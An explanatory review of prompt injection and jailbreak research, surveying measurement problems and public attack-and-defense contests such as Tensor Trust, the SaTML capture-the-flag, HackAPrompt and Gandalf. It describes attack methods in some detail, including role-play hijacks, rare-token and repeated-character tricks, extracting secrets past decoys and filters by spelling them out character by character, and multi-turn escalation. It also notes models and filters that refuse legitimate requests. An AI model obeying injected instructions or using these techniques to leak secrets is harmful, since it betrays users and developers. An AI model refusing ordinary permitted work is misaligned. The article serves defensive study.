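# The Arms Race Between Human Prompt Attackers and Prompt Defenders

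## Prompt attacks, prompt defenses and how success is counted

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Companies turn these models into products by placing standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the customer types. These instructions might be to answer questions about the company's software, keep certain details private or refuse certain requests. Attackers write text that makes the model disregard the instructions. Defenders try to stop them by wording the instructions better, training the model or building software around it. Hobbyists, security researchers and AI companies now attack and defend models in public competitions with prize money, in laboratory experiments and in products in daily use.

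### One sequence of tokens

For example, an assistant might summarize a person's email. In the system prompt, the developer tells the model to list urgent messages first and to treat the text of emails as information only. When the user asks what came in this morning, the software fetches the new messages. One is a seed catalogue that ends with a request for any AI assistant to put the catalogue at the top of its list. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a spammer who has a similar aim.

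The software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the messages into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The catalogue's last line and the developer's rule are both tokens in this text. Training has made the model good at carrying out requests, and the line is a request. Whether the catalogue ends up on top depends on how strongly training has taught the model to favor the rule over the line, and no separate mechanism decides between them.

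Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older database weakness in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix has no counterpart in a language model, because the model doesn't separate commands from data and only ever predicts the next token. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported the same view from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP.

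Developers mark each passage a model processes with role tags, special tokens that identify it as system text, user text, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or the output of a tool such as the mail fetcher. Training then teaches the model to give system text more authority than user text, and to use tool output without obeying instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the model keeps track of these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, where the style of the text affected the classifier's results more than the tags did. On average, it gave the model's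 reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags.

That was one conversation in one open model, but the effect also showed up in behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents (models that act through tools) leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. The email assistant is therefore more likely to obey a line in the catalogue if it sounds like the user, whatever tag surrounds it.

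### The first statements of the problem

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, was supposed to translate a sentence but instead obeyed an instruction inside it. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the weakness prompt injection and traced it to developers' practice of building prompts by joining strings of text. The post also describes two defenses that failed. Goodside had added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but the model still obeyed the instruction in the text. Goodside then proposed putting the untrusted text in a quoted data format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got past the quoting. Willison hoped that model providers would offer separate channels for instructions and data, as databases do, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult,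 if not impossible, on current architectures. Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted that he knew reliable remedies for SQL injection but none for prompt injection.

All of these attackers typed their text into the model themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can also reach other people's systems by leaving instructions where a model will read them, such as on a web page or in an email. The team demonstrated the web page attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed text that the person viewing the page could not see.

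### Kinds of attack and places for a defense

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model. In indirect prompt injection, as in the seed catalogue example, the text is in material the model reads while working, such as an email, web page or file. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid. A jailbreak usually defeats the intentions of the company that built the model, while an indirect injection usually harms the user, whose mail may leak. A user's message that imitates a system prompt to lift a restriction is both a jailbreak, because of its aim, and a direct injection, because of its method.

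Defenders can intervene in four places. A prompt-level defense is wording in the system prompt or around the untrusted text, such as the email assistant's rule that emails are information only. It requires no change to the model or the surrounding software. One common design uses delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A filter is a separate program or model that checks or alters the assistant's input or output, and it might flag the catalogue before the assistant opens it. A model-level defense trains the model itself to be more resistant. A system-level defense is software that limits what an agent can do even when an injection has succeeded. David C recommends a simple rule of this kind, under which a model processing a stranger's text has only the privileges the stranger would have. The catalogue might still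 reach the top of the list, but it could not cause the assistant to forward the user's mail.

Any of these defenses can stop every attack if it makes the product unusable. For example, an assistant that refuses to open email is immune to injection by email. Toyer and colleagues ruled out such defenses in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard a secret code. Players could not save a defense that rejected the correct code.

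### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attacker replays a fixed set of attacks, usually ones that worked on some earlier model. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defense and revises the attack after seeing each response. The choice between them can change whether a defense appears to work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

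Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers have assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote on the subject in 1883. A defense that fails once its design is public depends on secrets, which tend to leak. The assumption suits prompt-level defenses especially well because they are text that the model can repeat. In September 2022, for example, Twitter users got a recruitment company's bot to recite its instructions.

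Anthropic notes in its 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for the model Claude Opus 5 that real attackers seldom know the deployment they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A high success rate for a well-informed, patient attacker therefore shows that a defense can fail, but does not predict how often it will fail in use.

Many tests fall between the two types. For its coding tests, Anthropic took an automated attacker that had refined its methods against earlier models and ran it against the new one. The result of such a test depends partly on transfer, which is when an attack succeeds, with little or no change, against a model or defense it was not written for.

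### Attack success rate and its denominators

Nearly every result in this field is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. The rate depends on what counts as one attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which contestants could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging. After removing duplicates, they had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They report the ASR per attempt, which is 3.2%, but it would be 12.8% if calculated per submission.

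Other studies use other units:

- Per scenario: Anthropic also reports the share of test scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeded.
- Per request: Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common convention that counts a forbidden request as a success if any of several responses complies.
- Per response: the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of rule-breaking responses by all responses to attacks, and sets the result beside the rate for the same requests with no attack applied.
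- Per attack encountered: Anthropic, in a post on its browser extension, gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but counted only the attacks that the model actually came across.

Mixing these units produces false rankings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2023 study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% against Llama 2, an open model of that year, and a rival method scored 31%. The higher-scoring method sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the other sampled only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a version of Llama 2 a set of requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same requests, under a slightly different judge.

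The choice of judge affects the measured success rate as much as the choice of unit does. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and scored the results in two ways. A check for the absence of stock refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. A language model that graded whether the answers were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes on one model were answers that only translated the request back into English.

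### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Dziemian and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of their 13 models. With *p* = 0.5%, the formula gives a chance of at least one success of about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. Such a low ASR therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can send a thousand emails for free.

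Real attempts are not independent, though, and we can check the formula against published figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for several numbers of attempts in a test with unusually strong attacks, and Anthropic's system card does the same for newer models. The fourth column below applies the formula to the rate in the third.

| Model and test | Attempts | ASR per attempt | Formula predicts | Observed | Reported by |
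|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed attacks | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios | Anthropic |

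The formula overshoots every time, and the last row shows why. An ASR of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them fell in a single scenario. Roughly one attempt in 13 succeeded there, while all 200 attempts at each of the other 13 scenarios failed, so the 0.54% average describes neither case. The formula overshoots whenever *p* differs between scenarios, because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens out as *p* grows, which makes the average chance of a break lower than the formula gives for the average *p*. If half of all scenarios had *p* = 1% and half had *p* = 0, the overall rate would be 0.5%, but a thousand attempts at each would break only half of them.

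Attempts also resemble one another. An attacker who rewords a failed idea learns little from the second failure, and Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large set of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. Skill varies too: a few contestants produced a disproportionate share of the results that Dziemian and colleagues collected. But an adaptive attacker learns from earlier attempts, so *p* can rise, and a defense that has held for a long time can then fail repeatedly in an afternoon.

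A long run of failed attacks proves less than it seems to, for the same reason. Willison (2026) discussed an email assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.6, whose prompt forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands based on anything in an email. It withstood 6,000 attempts. If those were independent draws from everything an attacker might try, we could be 95% confident that *p* was below about 0.05%, which still allows some 500 successes in a million emails. But they presumably weren't, and an attack that nobody in the crowd thought of might succeed. Willison took the result as a sign that training had made injection much harder, but still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

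### Four questions about the contest

One question is whether defenses converge, meaning that defenders working separately arrive at the same few designs and that those designs lower the ASR to a stable level. Another is how often new technique classes appear, which a defender who has blocked the old ones needs to know. A technique class is a group of attacks that work on the model in the same way, whatever their wording or goal. Attackers keep producing new wording, but new classes are much rarer.

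Another question is what form the co-evolution takes. One side may be pulling ahead, old attacks may return once defenders stop guarding against them, or the two sides may show Red Queen dynamics, in which each must keep changing to hold its position against the other. This question is the most practical one for anyone who writes system prompts. Theorists have proved, under stated assumptions, that no perfect defense exists. Developers can live with an imperfect defense, but they need to know whether one written in the prompt stays effective after attackers have had time to study it.

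## Games in which players write both attacks and defenses

To judge whether defenses converge, researchers need many defenses written independently by people with an incentive to write good ones. Since 2023, several games and competitions have produced such defenses by having players or teams write both attacks and defenses.

### The Tensor Trust bank

Toyer and colleagues opened the largest of these games, Tensor Trust, in 2023. Each player has an account at an imaginary bank, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo controls access to it. To protect the account, the player writes an opening defense, a secret access code and a closing defense. When someone tries to enter, the game places that person's text between the two defenses and sends the result to the model. If the model replies "access granted", the visitor takes a share of the owner's money. Any other reply earns the owner a small sum. Attackers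 may choose any account, but they cannot see its defenses or access code.

The game saves a defense only if the code opens the account, so a player cannot win by telling the model to refuse everyone. This rule also created a weakness, because the model has to recognize the code and many players therefore wrote it into their defense. An attacker could get the model to repeat its instructions, find the code and use it to log in. Toyer and colleagues call this prompt extraction. In prompt hijacking, the attacker gets the model to grant access without learning the code.

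The codes were useful again when the team ran a selection of the players' attacks against other models. The smallest version of Llama 2 resisted 66% of the hijacking attacks, while Anthropic's Claude 2 resisted 53%. But the Llama model also rejected 81% of the correct codes, once responding that it would be unethical to deny a person access over one answer. Ranking the models by blocked attacks alone would have placed a nearly unusable system above Claude 2. GPT-4 resisted 84% of the attacks and accepted 82% of the codes.

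The first release of the data contained 126,808 attacks (69,906 distinct) and 46,457 defenses (39,731 distinct). Toyer and colleagues raised the totals to more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defenses in a later version of their paper. Their analysis of strategies dates from the first release.

### Sixteen strategies and how players copied them

The researchers ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, on 3,912 different attacks that had succeeded. It produced 41 groups. They read samples from each, dropped the groups that made no sense, merged similar ones and ended with 16 strategies. The table sorts the strategies by how they work on the model.

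| How the attack works | Strategies, with the number of attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the model off from the defense above it | Blocks of repeated characters (304); claims that the earlier text was ambiguous or wrong (193); new or changed instructions (161) | 658 |
| Turns the request into another task | Fixed opening words for the reply (221); writing code (126); running code (35); explaining the instructions to confirm understanding (31) | 413 |
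| Asks outright | A direct request or order (374) | 374 |
| Supplies a fiction | A talking door (109); a poem or story (52); another role (22) | 183 |
| Exploits a defect in the model's vocabulary | A rare token (83) | 83 |
| Imitates a successful login | A placeholder for the code (51); invented examples of access (26) | 77 |
| Changes the writing | No spaces (29); binary code (22) | 51 |

These counts are rough. They add up to 1,839, so more than half of the successful attacks fit none of the 16 strategies. Many attacks also combined several strategies, with one part to make the model ignore the opening defense and another to make it produce the winning words. Several strategies share a mechanism, so players found fewer than 16 distinct classes of technique.

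Toyer and colleagues tracked the most common strategies each week for nine weeks. At first, most players simply asked for access or for the instructions. Later, many had the model role-play as a sentient door with a new access code that the attacker chose. By the end, they were using a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat and that often made the model disregard the defense around it.

Players learned these tricks largely from their own losses. The game showed players every attack on their own account, and they could replay these attacks against a revised defense or use them on other players. They also added the useful parts of attacks that had robbed them to their own attacks. According to Toyer and colleagues, a successful strategy spread this way until most active accounts had a defense against it, which produced the waves in the chart.

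The chart is better evidence of how a strategy spread than of why it faded. It counts only attacks, and a strategy's share can fall because defenses caught up or because players found a better strategy. Distinguishing between these explanations requires matching dated attacks with the defenses they were used against.

Some of the new ideas came from outside the game. A blogger had already listed the rare token as one of several that GPT-3.5 Turbo mishandled, and a Twitter user had shown that repeating one character many times could make the model produce random web text. Tensor Trust players were apparently the first to use such repetition for prompt injection.

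Copying also reduced variety, because the richest players kept using the same attacks on accounts with weak defenses. Toyer and colleagues divided the players into three ranks by wealth and at first barred them from attacking anyone more than one rank below, but this gave the best players little reason to invent new attacks. The team then let them attack poorer accounts again under restrictions that varied with the target, such as using no vowels or only standard English words and punctuation. Some of the variety in the data therefore comes from the game's rules, and an odd-looking attack may be a response to a ban on vowels rather than to a better defense.

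### What the defenders wrote

Successful defenses in Tensor Trust were plainer than the attacks. In a random sample of those that worked on more than one model, Toyer and colleagues kept finding the same elements:

- a simple rule about which code to accept and what to answer otherwise
- a warning that the text came from an untrusted user
- a role for the model, such as a password system
- delimiters around the visitor's text
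- repeated instructions or worked examples.

The warning and the delimiters had both already failed against GPT-3 in September 2022. The team did not measure how much each element contributed, so their popularity a year later shows only what players thought of or copied, not what worked.

Some players went further and used the prompt to ban the kinds of attacks that had beaten them before. One of them banned poems, chat logs, scripts in a long list of programming languages and messages that began with certain brackets. Each ban targeted an attack that players were using at the time. Such a list grows with every new attack strategy, but the game allowed only 300 tokens for the opening defense and 200 for the closing one.

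Other defenders relied on defects in the product. Some chose an access code that was itself a prompt injection, which overrode a defense that would have confused any other visitor. Players also found a string that often caused an error in OpenAI's interface when the model tried to print it, which could block the attacker's submission. Such defenses were useless on any other model, and the researchers tried to remove them before building their benchmark.

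Role tags helped little at the time. The team varied which parts of the text carried the system tag and which carried the user tag, and GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 19% to 31% of a sample of hijacking attacks across these arrangements. Developers have since trained models to give system text more weight, and GPT-4's score shows how quickly attacks written for one model can become less effective. Tensor Trust is good evidence of how players behave, but its success rates describe a model that is now more than three years old.

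### A contest with separate phases

A competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, gave defenders stronger tools. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. The "flag" was a random string of six letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2. Teams first wrote defenses to keep the model from revealing the string. After this phase closed, they tried to extract other teams' strings.

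Each defense consisted of text for the system prompt and two optional filters on the model's replies. One filter was a Python program, and the other was an instruction to a language model to check or rewrite the reply. Each part could have at most 512 characters. To exclude defenses that made the model useless, the organizers tested each defended model on questions from two academic benchmarks and in trial conversations. Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted a total of 72 defenses, of which the organizers accepted 44.

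Attackers could practice without limit on copies of each defense that contained random secrets. For points, they had to extract a fixed secret with at most ten guesses. A team's score for one defense was

(max(0, 1050 − 50*c*) + *b*) × 0.85^*n*,

where *c* is the number of scored chats the team had used, *b* a bonus for speed (normally 200, 100 or 50 points for the first three teams) and *n* the number of teams that had extracted the secret. Suppose two teams broke a defense, and the faster one needed three chats. It earned (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85², or about 795 points. After 21 chats only the bonus was left. The factor 0.85^*n* also served as the score of the defense, so the winning defense was the one that the fewest teams had broken.

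Attackers obtained the secret in 5,461 of 137,063 chats (4%), and they broke each of the 44 defenses at least once. The 4% figure makes the defenses look stronger than they were, because it is a rate per chat and includes practice sessions. The chats involved 1,186 different pairings of an attacking team with a defense, and the team obtained the secret at least once in 610 of those pairings (51%).

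Persistence within a conversation also helped. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful chats but in only 6% of the failed ones. The winning teams reported that starting with a few harmless questions made the model more willing to answer the one that mattered.

### Decoys, capital letters and the attackers' answer

All three winning defenses used decoys, which are false secrets placed in the prompt beside the real one. A decoy is meant to make a successful attacker extract the wrong string, not to keep the model from being deceived. The team WreckTheLine planted five. The team Hestia expected attackers to ask for the first secret in the prompt, so it labeled one of its decoys as the first secret.

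Because the model might still print the real string, the teams also wrote Python filters that searched each reply for it and for close variants. Hestia and a third team, RSLLM, also removed the original capitalization from every reply. Hestia's program put the whole text in capitals and then had a language model restore normal capitalization. This works for ordinary English, which has rules for capitals, but it can't recover the capitals in a random string. Six letters can have 2⁶ = 64 patterns of capitals, and an attacker had only ten guesses.

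The attackers worked out these defenses from the models' replies. WreckTheLine, which also won a prize for its attacks, noticed that a model returned the same wrong strings however the team phrased the request. A model making mistakes would presumably have given different answers, so the team concluded that the strings were decoys. The team collected the decoys one at a time and told the model to disregard the ones already found, until it returned the real secret.

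Attackers got around the filters by asking for a description of the string instead of the string itself. WreckTheLine had the model list each character separately and state whether it was a digit, a capital or a small letter. Another prizewinning team invented a code in which the number of times the model repeated an ordinary word showed the type of character. Changing the capitalization of the output did not erase this information, and the filter could not find the secret to remove it.

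Some filters helped the attackers. A few defenses reacted in a distinctive way only when the reply contained the true secret, so an attacker could test a candidate string in conversation without using any of the ten guesses. When a filter replaced the secret's characters wherever they occurred, attackers could identify those characters by asking simple questions about the alphabet.

GPT-3.5 Turbo followed defensive instructions better, yet six of the seven best defenses ran on Llama 2. Hestia's members explained that GPT-3.5 Turbo was harder to trick, but once tricked, it could encode the secret in complicated ways that the filters missed. Llama 2 was easier to trick, but it usually printed the secret with only slight changes, which a filter could catch.

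### Similar designs without a working design

The SaTML teams worked separately and had not yet seen any attacks, but they arrived at similar defenses, which combined decoys with a filter that looks for the secret. Debenedetti and colleagues report that attackers often assumed, correctly, that other teams had built defenses like their own. Two of the three winning attack teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, had also written winning defenses, and knowing how they had protected their own secret gave them a good start on breaking other teams' defenses.

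This kind of similarity among defenses helps attackers. WreckTheLine started with one general attack and adapted it to each defense, and another winning team took nearly the same approach. If the 44 defenses had differed more, attackers would have had to do more work from scratch for each one.

The contest rules probably explain part of the similarity. Every team had the same small allowance of text, protected the same kind of secret, and had to keep that secret in the prompt. Decoys suit a contest with ten guesses, but a company can protect a password better by never giving it to the model.

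Attackers broke all three winning defenses, so none of this shows that the teams converged on something that works. The winners also disagreed about which wording helped. RSLLM tried threatening the model with fines and moral consequences, found that this did little, and dropped it. WreckTheLine devoted one of the three parts of its prompt to describing disclosure as harmful and illegal, hoping to trigger the model's safety training. Both teams won prizes, and the contest scored only whole defenses, so its results cannot show which team was right about the threats.

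Decoys also become less effective as they become more common, because attackers come to expect them. Hestia's members accepted that decoys were not robust, but thought a general principle of that kind might hold up better than a list of known attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest looking for designs that systematically make attacks harder, and note that fixed decoys are especially easy for attackers to learn.

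The contest's six-character secret was easy to steal piece by piece, but it was also unusually easy to filter, because the defender knew exactly what must not appear. A company that wants to keep other customers' data out of a reply has no such string to search for. A greater limitation is that no team could change its defense once the attacks had begun, so the finding that every defense was broken applies to fixed defenses that attackers could practice on. A developer who notices a leak in a deployed system can change the prompt the same day.

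### Defenders who could revise

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, in which five university teams built attacking programs and five others built defended coding assistants. The teams competed in four tournaments and could revise their systems between tournaments. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, with at most five messages from each side. The attackers tried to obtain malicious code, insecure code or help with a cyberattack, so most of their attacks were jailbreaks.

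People designed these systems, but language models wrote the messages. The defenders all started from the same coding model, and they could retrain it and add filters as well as write prompts, so the results provide little evidence about prompt-level defenses in particular.

The organizers heavily penalized defenses that made a system less useful. They multiplied a team's rate of successful defense by the fourth power of the share of usefulness its system had kept, so a system that kept 90% of its usefulness lost about a third of its score. For attackers, they multiplied the attack success rate by a measure of variety. That measure compared wording, so a team could earn credit by rephrasing the same attack.

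The attackers' rankings changed considerably between tournaments. Goyal and colleagues believe this was partly because successful teams had exposed their best attacks, which defenders then guarded against. The defenders at SaTML could only watch, so they could not respond this way. The attackers also adapted. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's program, which first probed each defender and then chose the attacks and goals that seemed most likely to succeed against it. Since both sides were changing, we cannot tell from the rankings alone how much the defenders' revisions achieved.

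Because exposing an attack put a team at a disadvantage, teams also had reason to save their best attack for the last tournament. Goyal and colleagues propose counting all tournaments toward the final ranking to remove that incentive. Attackers outside contests have the same incentive and may prefer to use a valuable attack rarely.

In Tensor Trust, the access code kept defenses useful but also revealed to attackers what the model had to accept. One of the attacks that Horal and colleagues built exploited a similar rule in another contest. The organizers had given defenders a collection of harmless requests that a useful assistant must answer. The team's program started with one of these requests, and its messages became more malicious over five turns. A defender could hardly refuse the first message, since it resembled the requests in the usefulness test.

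### The AgentBeats Security Arena

The largest recent contest is the AgentBeats Security Arena, which the cloud company Lambda ran in March and April 2026 with a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its organizers presented it at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Here too, people wrote programs that had a model write the attacks. Each team submitted an attacking program, a defending program or both. The programs assembled prompts, kept records and interpreted replies, while gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote the text for both sides during each battle. The results are therefore evidence about how people design automated attackers and defenders, and only indirectly about how they word prompts.

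Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* reports that teams made 574 submissions over 27 days, with two rounds a day, and that each program faced the ten best opponents at the time. The organizers checked that a defender still helped with harmless requests before counting its score. The attacker remembered its earlier attempts in a battle, but the organizers wiped the defender's memory after every request so that it couldn't detect one attack and then refuse everything that followed.

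After this public phase, the organizers ran the programs on 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In one, the model reviewed expenses, and the attacker controlled the justification for a claim. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports that attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 battles, or 20%, with up to ten attempts per battle. This excludes 838 battles in which the defending program failed for technical reasons. The rate also depends on how success is judged. Stricter checks on the same battles give 14%, while the original competition labels give 23% with the technical failures included. In a talk at the workshop, *Securing Agents in the Wild*, Jain warned that simple automatic judges often mistake a safe refusal for a successful attack.

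Every defender used the same model, so the large differences between them came from the teams' designs. Attackers won 29.6% of battles against the organizers' basic defender, 8.5% against the best entry without frequent technical failures, and 32.2% against the worst entry. Attack success rates and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated across teams, so the stronger defenders did not succeed by refusing harmless requests, although the organizers measured helpfulness on different scenarios.

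Yet the teams' defenders, while reducing the frequency of each weakness, still lost most often in largely the same scenarios as the basic defender. Jain and colleagues ranked the 21 scenarios by how often the basic defender lost, and again by the average losses of the other 20 defenders. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that a team's wording and code mostly changed the level of risk, while the model and the task determined which scenarios were riskiest. It does not show that the teams wrote similar defenses, because some scenarios are easier to attack and all the defenders shared one model.

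Attacks that relied on a general mechanism did better in unfamiliar scenarios. In Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the organizers sorted 1,433 winning attacks into ten groups. Four groups, containing 46% of the attacks, each succeeded in several scenarios. A made-up prior approval, for example, worked on both an expense reviewer and a program that reorders industrial supplies. One team's attacker recognized the public scenarios and used a prepared attack for each. That team fell at least 13 places when the scenarios changed, while another team, whose attacker used a general list of mechanisms, climbed at least 13.

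The organizers also tested the effect of the memory rules, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the small model. In one set of battles, with up to 15 attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36, while those who could not won none of 36. In another set, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against defenders with no memory and 17 of 54 against defenders who could see the earlier exchanges. The contest's rules thus favored the attacker, but not unrealistically, since a real attacker can often open a new session with a model that has no memory of earlier attempts.

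Finally, Jain and colleagues tested a prompt-level defense on these larger models. They added one paragraph to the defender's prompt, telling it to distrust later additions to a document when they contradicted its main part. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the attacks and could adapt them to the new prompt. Over six scenarios, the paragraph reduced the attack success rate per battle from 41% to 26%. More than half of the improvement came from two scenarios in which the attacker forged authority, such as corrected review scores for a rejected paper. In those two scenarios, the attacker's wins fell from 23 to 0 in 90 battles.

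Results in the other scenarios changed less. In one, a coding assistant had to keep a previous user's password secret, much as the models in Tensor Trust and at SaTML had to guard a code. The new paragraph did not mention secrets, and the attacker won 18 of 45 battles with it and the same number without it.

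## Contests against defenses set by the organizers

When every team writes its own defense, as at SaTML 2024, the results are hard to compare because two defenses can differ in wording, filters and effort all at once. Organizers who write the defenses themselves can build levels that differ in one component, have thousands of people attack each level, and measure how much each defense hinders ordinary users. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, regards contests with human attackers as a better way to learn how defenses will hold up against real adversaries. But in contests with organizer-written defenses, no defenders compete, so a level's strength depends on how much effort the organizers put into it, and the level usually stays fixed while attackers study it.

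### HackAPrompt

HackAPrompt, held in 2023, was the first large contest of this kind. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts. Each of the ten levels was a prompt for an everyday task, such as translation, with a gap for the contestant's text. The contestant had to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a key hidden in the prompt. Some levels banned certain words, and one put a backslash before every character of the input. Contestants could choose GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo or the open model FLAN-T5-XXL.

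The organizers had followed the best practice of the time and believed their prompts were robust, but contestants solved nine of the ten levels within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji and may have no solution. On the practice page, 7.7% of 560,161 attempts succeeded. Of the 41,596 prompts that contestants submitted for points, 83.2% succeeded, because most people submitted only what had already worked.

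The scoring rules influenced the attacks. Success against GPT-3.5 Turbo counted double, but that model tended to add text after the required phrase, which invalidated the answer. One team padded its input with thousands of tokens so that the model had room to reply with only five tokens. This technique, which the organizers called context overflow, moved several teams up the leaderboard. It mainly solved a problem that the contest had created, since extra text after a password wouldn't matter to someone trying to steal it.

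Schulhoff and colleagues cataloged 29 techniques, some from earlier literature, and concluded that prompt-based defenses do not work. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a handful of fixed prompts on three 2023 models failed against thousands of people with hundreds of tries a day. The organizers opened a successor contest with Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025). They have since released about 16,900 entries from one of its tracks, but attacks alone do not show which defenses held.

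### Gandalf and the cost to ordinary users

Lakera, a security company, has run an online game called Gandalf since May 2023. Players try to extract a password from a model's system prompt, and the defenses get stronger with each level. More than a million people have played. In late 2024 Lakera turned the game into a randomized experiment, which Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues describe in *Gandalf the Red* (2025). Over five weeks, about 15,400 players sent 279,675 prompts. The software randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: a general chatbot, a summarizer, or a chatbot that discusses only wizards.

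The first level had no defense, and the second had a short prompt forbidding disclosure. Players who passed both met three levels in random order, and a final level combined the defenses of those three. The team also sent harmless requests to every level of the general chatbot. A thousand were typical requests, and 60 were borderline requests, such as a question about good ways to protect a password, that the team wrote to resemble attacks. The table gives the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot.

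| Defense | Players who failed | Attacks per successful player | Typical requests refused | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short prompt and word filter | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short prompt and a model as filter | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long, detailed prompt | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

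The combined defense seems weaker than the long prompt because only players who had beaten all three middle levels could attempt it. Across the three models, 24.4% of the players with the general chatbot passed the middle levels and 0.7% passed the last level, although some of those who didn't pass had presumably stopped playing.

The long prompt scored high for a prompt-level defense, but Pfister and colleagues put more work into it than into the model filter, and they warn against ranking the types of defense on these results. For the first three weeks, the long prompt also mistakenly contained a second, wrong password, which was in effect a decoy like those at SaTML. The team did not investigate how much it helped.

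The long prompt also shortened GPT-4's answers to harmless requests, a drawback that refusal rates don't measure. Their median length was about 85% of the undefended model's answers, compared with 98% under the short prompt. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure under the long prompt was 89%, and that model refused none of the borderline requests.

The word filter caused most of the refusals. It blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", so a person who asked how passkeys differ from passwords got no answer.

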